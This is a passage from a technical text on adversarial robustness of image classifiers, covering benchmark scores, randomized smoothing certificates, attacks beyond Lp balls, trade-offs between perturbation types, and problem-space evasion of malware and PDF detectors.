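The highest figure, 75.28%, comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 networks from RobustBench. It is for a network with an addition called MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the network's internal values after training. But Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same network at 73.10%. Bunzel reports AutoAttack results, and the lower number may come from a different attack. If both describe the same network, the lower one is the better estimate, since each is an upper bound. There is also some reason to be careful with this kind of defence, because a small change to a flattened value has no effect on the output. The rounding defence hid its gradient in the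 same way.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, by their own evaluation. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a great deal of data, and trained it mostly on pictures from an image generator. Longer training raised the network's accuracy from 72.17% after 2,000 rounds to 74.97% after 10,000.

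| CIFAR10 network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Who reports the robust figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet with MeanSparse | 75.28% or 73.10% | 93.60% | Bunzel; Croce and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 74.97% | 95.76% | Wu and colleagues |
| WideResNet | 73.71% | 93.68% | Bartoldson and colleagues; Croce and colleagues |

All of these are far above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. Progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

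In Bunzel's survey, the top RobustBench model for ImageNet at 4/255 is a Swin-L network with MeanSparse. It has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and gets 78.80% of unaltered pictures right. The Swin-L in the table from Reznik and colleagues scored 62.3% without MeanSparse, but it was tested on only 1,000 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two scores are too close to show which network is better. Neither score is comparable with the CIFAR10 scores, because the ImageNet limit is half as large and the pictures are much bigger.

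### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a defended network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but seldom report an undefended network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel provides this comparison by subtracting the accuracy of an ordinary, or "vanilla", network from that of each defended one. A result of −6 means that the defended network gets six more unaltered pictures in every hundred wrong than the vanilla one.

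Compared with the best ordinary network, the defended CIFAR10 networks under the L∞ bound lose 12.0 points of accuracy on average, and the ten most robust lose 5.9. On ImageNet the average loss is 17.9 points, and the ten most robust lose 13.1. When accuracy starts high, losing a few points can mean many more errors. The best ordinary CIFAR10 network gets 0.5% of pictures wrong, while the one with MeanSparse gets 6.4% wrong, almost thirteen times as many.

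Not all of this loss comes from making networks robust, since the best ordinary networks also differ in design and sometimes in training data. Bunzel therefore compares each defended network with an ordinary one of the same or a related architecture. The average loss in accuracy is 7.6 points on CIFAR10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 of its comparisons use exactly the same architecture, while more than half of the CIFAR10 comparisons use a related one with a published accuracy.

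Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered pictures depends partly on how often attacks occur. RobustBench includes an ordinary CIFAR10 network that gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. By Goodfellow's formula, the 73.71% network from the table has higher expected accuracy than this one once attacks make up more than 1.5% of inputs. The threshold rises to 7.3% against an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy, also assumed to fail on every attacked picture. A designer can also give up some robustness for fewer errors on unaltered pictures. MixedNUTS, another RobustBench entry, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% on unaltered pictures and 69.71% under attack.

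### A ceiling near 90%

The 73.71% network was the record when Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024. They had asked whether more computing power could solve the CIFAR10 problem, and trained hundreds of networks to find out. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of training pictures $D$. With training pictures of ideal quality, one of these formulas simplifies to

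$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. The last term, $E$, remains and corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even getting close to that accuracy would be impractical with the methods of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

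To find out why some errors remained, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network had misclassified. The three people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so low resolution alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

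Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their original label. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a different animal. In the rest, no object was clear. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

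The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is striking, but both are rough. One extrapolates a curve far beyond the networks it was fitted to. The other depends on three people from the research team and on an assumption about 7,371 pictures they didn't label. This second estimate also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool the people.

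If the ceiling is about right, a reported score of 98% at this ε should prompt suspicion. To reach it, a network would have to keep labeling some pictures "horse" when people see something else in them. Either the attack was too weak to produce such pictures, or the network is ignoring changes that alter what people see.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it doesn't depend on a search. For large networks, researchers most often use randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Croce and colleagues exempt it from their warning about randomized defences because it comes with a proof.

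Smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier $f$. To classify a picture $x$, the defender makes many copies, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common answer. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is about 64 of 256 levels. This is heavy noise, so $f$ needs training or other help to classify the copies well.

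Suppose $f$ answers "horse" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and an attacker moves the picture by an L2 distance $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of "horse" answers can fall only by a limited amount. The certificate comes from calculating the largest possible fall.

1. The defender assumes nothing about $f$ except that its "horse" region contains a share $p$ of the original cloud.
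2. Among all regions with that share, the one that loses most when the cloud moves lies entirely on one side of a flat boundary, at right angles to the move, with the cloud moving away from it. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.)
3. Only distance along the direction of the move now matters, which reduces the problem to a single normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the move, the share of "horse" answers is at least

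$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

4. "Horse" is certain to remain the most common answer while this share is above one half. Φ(0) is one half, so the condition holds as long as

$$r<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.25, at least about 91% of the noisy copies still get the answer "horse".

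The radius grows slowly as $p$ approaches 1. At the same σ, it is 0.17 for $p$ = 0.75, 0.32 for 0.9 and 0.77 for 0.999. More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the picture. If σ doubles to 0.5 but $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.88, the radius rises only from 0.58 to 0.59.

### What the certificate covers

The radius applies to one picture and to the smoothed classifier $g$. No L2 change within that radius can alter the answer, regardless of how the attacker searches or how much they know about the network. The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. If $g$ classifies a horse as a dog, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every picture within the radius.

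The certificate itself also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender can't compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 copies and took a lower limit for $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, so each picture has at most a one in a thousand chance of receiving too large a radius. The number of copies also limits the radius. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius the defender can claim is about 0.95 if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, and 0.38 if there are only 100 copies and they all agree. In everyday use, $g$ also has to be estimated by sampling, so each prediction takes many runs of the network and can occasionally differ from the answer the proof covers.

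A certified L2 radius of 0.58 doesn't settle a claim about the standard L∞ ball of radius 8/255, because the two radii measure distance differently. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 picture by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74, which is three times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 0.58 covers fewer than three brightness levels per value.

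The L2 limit is even tighter for larger pictures. An ImageNet picture usually enters a network as 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values. At an L2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can raise only about a ninth of these values, each by a single level.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated limit. Apart from the small sampling risk, it is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before passing the picture to an existing classifier.

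On CIFAR10 at the same radius, their method certified a robust accuracy of roughly 65%. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has a robust accuracy of 86.06% at that radius, measured with AutoAttack. The gap of about 21 points shows how much accuracy a defender may have to give up today to get a proof. Because the two results come from different networks, we can't use the gap to measure how far AutoAttack overstates the transformer's robustness.

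The trade-off is worse for the L∞ bound of 8/255, where smoothing's L2 radius helps little. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) certified about 40% of CIFAR10 pictures with a network designed to limit how fast its output can change, but it classified only about 55% of unaltered pictures correctly.

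## Testing other kinds of change

Neither a robust accuracy figure nor a certificate covers changes outside its ball, and some of those changes are hard to see. Take a colour picture 32 pixels high, like those in CIFAR10, with one sharp vertical edge where the brightness jumps by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes a single column. That column has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 96 values change by 0.5, and the L2 distance is

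$$\sqrt{96\times 0.5^2}=\sqrt{24}\approx 4.9.$$

A person sees almost no difference between the two pictures. Yet the L2 distance between them is more than eight times the certified radius of 0.58 from the smoothing example, and nearly three times the distance from the centre of the standard L∞ ball to its farthest corner. The shift measures 0.5 in the L∞ norm, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. Blurring the edge evenly over five columns reduces the L2 distance only to about 2.2. Raising the L2 limit ε to 4.9 would cover the sharp-edged shift, but it would also cover much more visible changes, such as turning eight black pixels white.

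A network might still handle shifts well, as people do, so a defender has to test for them separately. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) attacked CIFAR10 networks with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 5.9%. A network trained against L∞ noise of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that noise, but only about 9% under rotations and shifts.

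Results can be much better on easier tasks. An undefended classifier scored 92.2% in the warm-up for the bird-or-bicycle contest, where it had to tell apart only two classes.

### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Shifts and rotations are two of the many changes an attacker might try, and a defender can't train against all of them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark for this situation. Defenders may train however they like, except on the attacks in the test, and the attacker has white-box access.

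Each attack is a formula $A$ that alters a picture $x$ according to a list of adjustable numbers δ:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The attacker uses PGD to search over δ instead of over the pixels. The Wood attack, for example, overlays the picture with rings like those in wood grain, and δ controls their pattern. The norm limits how far the attacker can adjust the pattern, but the pixels may change a lot.

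Kaufmann and colleagues wrote 18 new attacks, adapted one more, and chose eight of the 19 for the main test. One of the eight is Wood. The other seven draw snowflakes, coloured polygons or stripy noise over the picture, bend it, make parts of it blocky, shift its colours in horizontal bands, or change the values in its compressed JPEG form. A network's score is its average accuracy over the eight attacks.

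Paid raters chose the right label from a list for 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. The colour-band attack was the hardest on them, at 80.2%, so a few of the networks' errors are excusable. The networks did far worse than the raters:

| ImageNet network | Unaltered pictures | L∞ noise, 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
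| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ noise | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

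Some robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. Training on L∞ noise raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy across the eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, although none of them simply adds noise to the pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that among adversarially trained networks, those that did better inside an Lp ball tended to do better on the new attacks. An Lp score can therefore help a defender choose between two such networks, but it's a poor estimate of accuracy against other attacks. The L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy inside the ball was 38.9%, about four times its average on the new attacks.

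The comparison is less useful for networks without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large gets nothing right inside the L∞ ball, yet its average on the new attacks is almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. It is a newer, larger network trained on more data. It still isn't the safer choice against an attacker who can also add L∞ noise, because that attacker would use it.

DINOv2 has the highest average in the table, but its score may be inflated. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with stronger attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy under L∞ noise fell from 15.3% to zero, and it stayed at zero when they halved the noise limit. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points under the same attacks. Since all eight of the new attacks also rely on PGD, a better search might lower DINOv2's 27.7%.

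Averaging over attacks also assumes the attacker picks one without regard to which works best. An attacker who can choose will use the most effective attack, so the last column of the table gives the highest accuracy a defender could expect. For the L2-trained ResNet-50, that is 0.3%, and it could be lower if the attacker chose an attack separately for each picture.

### How much depends on the search

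Adversarial training defends well against changes that an attacker has optimised, but it can make a network less accurate when changes arise by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with δ drawn at random, which is closer to ordinary bad weather or a faulty camera. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% right, ahead of the L2-trained version at 43.2% and the L∞-trained version at 40.6%. When the attacker searched for the worst δ instead, the ordinary network came last. A defender who tests only with random snow or blur could reject the network that is more robust to an attacker.

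The attacker's access to the network also matters. With white-box access, the eight attacks cut a small vision transformer's average accuracy to 6.5%. When Kaufmann and colleagues optimised the attacks on a ResNet-50 and then tested the resulting images on the transformer, its accuracy was 60.0%, not far below its 69.2% against random versions of the attacks. The low scores in the table apply to an attacker who has the defender's network or a close copy. An attacker working from a substitute network might do much less damage, at least with these attacks.

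### Changes between versions of the benchmark

Readers may see very different numbers for the same defence because the benchmark has changed. An earlier version of the paper had only four new attacks and used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It scored networks by comparing their accuracy with that of networks trained on the attack being tested, so a score of 100 meant matching their accuracy. On that scale, L2 training raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7. The latest version, from October 2023, uses all 1,000 classes and reports plain accuracy, which is why L2 training now scores 13.9%.

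Both versions recommend L2 training over L∞ training, but the advantage in the latest version is less general than the averages suggest. Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained ResNet-50 gets 39.7% right and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained model averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. On CIFAR10, L2 training did better in one comparison, 45.8% to 41.5%, and the two methods tied in another that used a very large set of generated images.

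The earlier version also reported that as the L∞ limit used in training rose beyond about 8/255, networks kept improving against L∞ noise but got worse on average against the wider set of attacks. Looking only at the L∞ score would have hidden this decline. The latest version does not repeat this finding, and it trains its ResNet-50s at limits up to 8/255, where the wider average is still rising.

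### Why resistance to noise can leave a model exposed to shifts

Tramèr and Boneh used an artificial task to show that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

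Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost pure noise, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker under an L∞ limit of 2η, or 0.04, can push every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. The same limit barely affects the strong feature $x_0$, whose size is 1, so a classifier that has to withstand L∞ noise should rely on it.

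But relying on $x_0$ exposes the classifier to a different attacker, who can change a few features a lot. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With an L1 limit of 2, this attacker can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1. A classifier that used the sum would hardly be affected, because a total change of 2 is 1% of 200.

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and resist both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh prove that none can. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 input after the L∞ attack, or a −1 input after the L1 attack. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and $q$ the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature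 points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\tfrac12(1+p-q)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1-p+q).$$

They add up to 1, so their average is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

For shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let $x_0$ vary around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1/α. A shift moves $x_0$ to one of $N$ places. If the attacker can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 places. A classifier that withstands L∞ noise relies on reading $x_0$ from a known place. After a shift, that place holds another value, and $x_0$ does not stand out because values near 1 are common among the weak features, which have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier could ignore all 49 places and use the remaining weak features, but L∞ noise can flip those.

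The proof again looks for an input that could have come from either label. L∞ noise can turn a +1 picture into one with a positive strong feature and weak features that point to −1. The harder part is to show that shifts can turn a −1 picture into nearly the same thing. Tramèr and Boneh do this by way of a hybrid picture that has no strong feature, only weak ones pointing to −1. A random shift hides the strong feature so well that a −1 picture becomes almost indistinguishable from the hybrid. The same is true of the picture the attacker wants to end up with, so a second shift can lead from the hybrid to that picture. The average error under the two attacks is therefore at least

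$$\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The last term is a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of places. For 49 places, 1/√N is about 0.14, but the formula doesn't give the constant that multiplies it.

Real pictures have far more structure than these grids of independent numbers. Recognising a horse doesn't depend on one pixel, and a network can recognise its shape wherever it appears. Tramèr and Boneh accept that simple distributions like these grids don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But the proof does show that robustness to small noise doesn't always bring robustness to shifts.

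### What it costs to train on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real networks face a similar conflict by training them on two kinds of attack at once. For each training picture, they ran both attacks and used whichever caused the larger loss. If there were no conflict, one network could resist each attack as well as a network trained on that attack alone. Its accuracy against an attacker who may use either would then be, at best, the lower of the two single-attack networks' accuracies.

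| Data and kinds of change | Best case without a conflict | One network, attacker picks either kind | Same network, attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞ and L1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR10, L∞ noise with shifts and rotations | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ noise with shifts and rotations | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Training one network against both kinds of attack lowers its score by five to eight points. Each score comes from 1,000 test pictures and has a margin of error of up to three points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but all three comparisons show one. The loss is much smaller than in the toy task, where no classifier could beat a coin toss. Against the CIFAR10 attacker who picks noise or shifts, the network trained on both got 65.7% right, while the one trained only on L∞ noise got 8.7%. That gain outweighs the five-point loss for a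 defender who expects both kinds of attack.

The last column, which is more worrying, covers an attacker who mixes the two kinds, using, for example, half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. On MNIST, this lowers accuracy by another 21 points, even though the network trained on both kinds and the attacker stays within the combined limit. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise lowers accuracy only slightly more, which fits a result that Tramèr and Boneh prove for classifiers that are almost linear near each picture. Shifts and rotations move content instead of adding to it, so they don't combine with noise as simply. A defender who has tested each change separately still has to test mixtures.

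Robustness can also transfer unevenly between two norms. On CIFAR10, the model trained against L1 noise kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ noise, while the model trained against L∞ noise kept only 16.4% under L1 noise.

The worst case was MNIST with L∞, L1 and L2 noise together. Separate networks for each type reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% respectively, but the best single network reached only 52.4% against an attacker who could use any of the three. Part of the reason is that networks trained against L∞ noise learn to ignore nearly everything below a brightness of 0.3, since most MNIST pixels are completely black and an attacker limited to 0.3 can't make them brighter than that. Under an L1 or L2 limit, an attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to choose.

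Relying on a gradient-based attack alone can badly mislead a tester. When Tramèr and Boneh used PGD to attack a network trained only against L∞ perturbations, it appeared to classify 78.1% of inputs correctly under L2 perturbations. When they added attacks that don't need gradients, its accuracy fell to 11.3%. A network's gradients can be useful for the kind of attack it was trained on and useless for another, so a test outside the original bound needs its own check that the attack is working.

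Training on several attacks may also help against attacks that were not used in training. On CIFAR10, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a network trained against several kinds of Lp noise together. It averaged 51.1% on their eight attacks, compared with 39.8% for a network trained on L∞ noise alone. The earlier version of their paper reported a smaller gain from a simpler form of joint training, which took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the score only from 50.7 to 50.9. The benefit may depend largely on how the designer combines the attacks.

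### When the network ignores a change that matters

All these tests look for networks that change their answer when they should keep it, but a network can also err by keeping its answer when it should change it. An extreme example is a program that labels every picture "horse". No perturbation can change its answer, but it also labels a picture of a ship "horse".

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks that exploit this second error. The attacker alters a picture until people would label it differently, while the network's answer stays the same. For example, a defence for MNIST can round every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. It resists L∞ noise well, because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. But an attacker can add a stroke of brightness 0.49 that turns a 1 into a 4 to anyone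 looking at it, and the rounding deletes the stroke before the image reaches the network.

The same flaw can cause both errors. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that has to tell whether a point lies on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer one of radius 1.3. The points have 500 coordinates, but the classifier uses only 490 of them to measure distance from the centre. It is still nearly always right on ordinary points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre lies in the ten ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly answers "inner". The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase its distance in those ten coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner". The classifier would pass a standard robustness test on inner points despite this flaw.

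To try this on real networks, Jacobsen and colleagues took a handwritten digit and searched the training set for a different digit that looked similar after a small rotation, shift or stretch. They then changed the original just enough to resemble it. The attack doesn't use the network. The L0 version altered about 26 of a picture's 784 pixels on average, and the L∞ version changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the standard limit for MNIST.

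Forty people then labelled a sample of the results. They saw a different digit from the original in 55% of the L0 cases and 21% of the L∞ cases. Networks trained to resist Lp noise agreed with the people less than 5% of the time on the successful L∞ attacks. Jacobsen and colleagues found that such networks were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended ones.

The 21% also means that a network that labels digits as people do could score at most about 79%, because the benchmark counts the human label for those digits as an error. The L∞ specialist that Tramèr and Boneh trained scored 91.1% at the same limit. If that score is accurate, the network must be failing to respond to some changes that people can see. The human study used only about a hundred altered digits, so the true maximum could be several points higher or lower.

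This conflict arises only when the ball is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) states that if every change within ε keeps the true label, then pictures with a changed label can exist only at distances greater than ε. A defender could then require the same answer throughout the ball without penalising correct behaviour. But the safe ε varies from picture to picture. A limit that is harmless for a clear 0 may be enough to turn one person's 4 into a 9, and the CIFAR10 images whose labels no longer fit show that the problem isn't confined to digits.

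The same paper argues that data augmentation, training on altered copies of the pictures, may reduce both kinds of error. Kaufmann and colleagues found encouraging evidence that it reduces errors caused by oversensitivity. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, to L∞ training on CIFAR10 raised average accuracy against their eight attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training reached only 15.0% against the attacks. These experiments don't test whether the network still responds to changes that alter the correct label.

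### Measuring distance as people see it

A more direct remedy would be to replace the Lp norm with a distance that agrees with human perception. The ball could then include a one-pixel shift while leaving out a stroke that turns a 1 into a 4. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, attempts this by comparing how two pictures affect an image classifier's internal values. In simplified form, the attacker may submit any $x'$ for which

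$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where φ turns a picture into a list of those internal values. The hope is that the values reflect shapes and textures more than individual pixels, so that two pictures that look alike to a person have similar lists. Training then follows the usual pattern of attacking the network and adjusting it, but within this new ball.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes:

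| Training | Unaltered pictures | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞ noise | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 noise | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual distance | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual distance with a further penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed the further penalty, which discourages large variation in the network's higher-level features. Perceptual training alone beats L2 training by only 1.2 points on the new attacks, though it is also 3.4 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. (The paper's text gives the best Lp result as 22.6%, which would make the gain 3.6 points, but its detailed results list 25.0%.) L2 training uses no model of perception, yet it achieves most of the improvement over the ordinary network. Even the best of the five networks fails on about 70% of the attacked pictures.

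The new distance also depends on a network, and networks can be insensitive to differences that people see. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports altering the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing the hidden values. If that happened with the values in φ, two pictures of different things would count as identical, and training would teach the network to give them the same label. The paper predates perceptual adversarial training, so it doesn't show that this distance fails in that way. But it is a reason for a defender to show people a sample of pictures from inside a perceptual ball before trusting a score based on that ball.

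## Comparing the claim with attacks on deployed filters

A perceptual distance suits an attacker whose image must still look like the original. Malware authors and phishers only need to preserve their payload, which for a phisher is a page where people will type their passwords. They earn money when a filter makes a mistake, so attacks on deployed filters help show what adversaries do when no perturbation bound limits them.

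### Feature space and problem space

A malware or phishing filter usually converts a file into a list of numbers, called features, and its classifier receives only that list. For instance, one kind of detector for malicious PDF files has a feature for each of several thousand structures that a PDF can contain. The feature is 1 if the file has the structure and 0 if it doesn't.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible lists the feature space, and the set of actual files, programs or messages the problem space. Let φ be the conversion, so that a file $z$ has the features φ(z). An attack in feature space finds a change δ that makes the classifier wrong about φ(z) + δ. The attacker then still needs a working file $z'$ for which

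$$\varphi(z')\approx\varphi(z)+\delta.$$

There may be no such file, and attackers usually can't run φ in reverse to look for one. This problem is rare with digital pictures, because the features can be the pixel values, and any list of legal pixel values is a picture.

Counting changed features can therefore mislead us about whether an attack still works. Deleting the entry that starts a PDF's malicious script may change only one feature, but it disables the attack. Padding the file with harmless objects may change hundreds of features and leave the payload intact.

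Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit. It may be safe to add code that does nothing, for example, but not to delete code that the program needs.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the altered object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with tests.
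- **Plausibility:** whether the object would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which steps outside the classifier the attack must survive, such as a scan that strips out unused code.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors did not meet the last of these. It only added entries to an app's declared list of permissions and other properties, and a defender could discard any permission the app never used.

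The constraints change the distance, as a small example shows. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for every feature an app has and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 5. Several features common in harmless apps have a weight of −2, so in feature space the attacker needs only three of them to bring the total to −1. In the problem space, the attacker has to add each one by copying working code from a harmless app, and that code brings other features with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If each piece of code brings five side-effect features with a combined weight of 0.5, it lowers the total by only 1.5. Three pieces leave the total at 0.5, so the attacker needs a fourth to reach −1.

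The attack has now changed 24 features, and the app is still harmful. A defender who tested every change of up to ten features would have missed this working attack, but would have found the three-feature attack that nobody can carry out.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack of this kind, which automatically transplants code from one app into another. Using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they showed that it could evade both the published Android malware detector DREBIN and a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion. Generating each altered app took a few minutes on average.

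### When training in feature space protected real files

Defenders often train against feature-space attacks anyway, because these attacks are easy to compute and don't require working malware. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether this training also protects against realizable attacks, which an attacker can carry out on an actual file.

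They used four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure, using 6,087 and 961 binary features respectively. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features based on a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. One version uses the numeric values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

The feature-space attacker starts from a malicious file's features $x_M$ and searches for the features $x$ that minimise

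$$f(x)+\lambda\,\|x-x_M\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious. When every feature is 0 or 1, the squared distance is just the number of features changed. With λ = 0.005, the value in most of the experiments, changing 100 features counts against the attacker as much as a rise of 0.5 in the score. The attack therefore penalizes changes instead of setting a limit ε, much as Dalvi and colleagues penalized their spammer for each added word. Tong and colleagues then used this attack for adversarial training.

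The main realizable attack, EvadeML, randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer that shows whether the file still behaves maliciously, and builds on the variants that do best. It needs the detector's scores but no access to its internals. It can try about 960 variants per file, 48 in each of up to 20 generations. Tong and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious test files and counted how many it could not get past each detector. For comparison, they also trained detectors on EvadeML, using 40 other files.

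| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on EvadeML | Trained in feature space | Feature space with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, original numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zeros and ones | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

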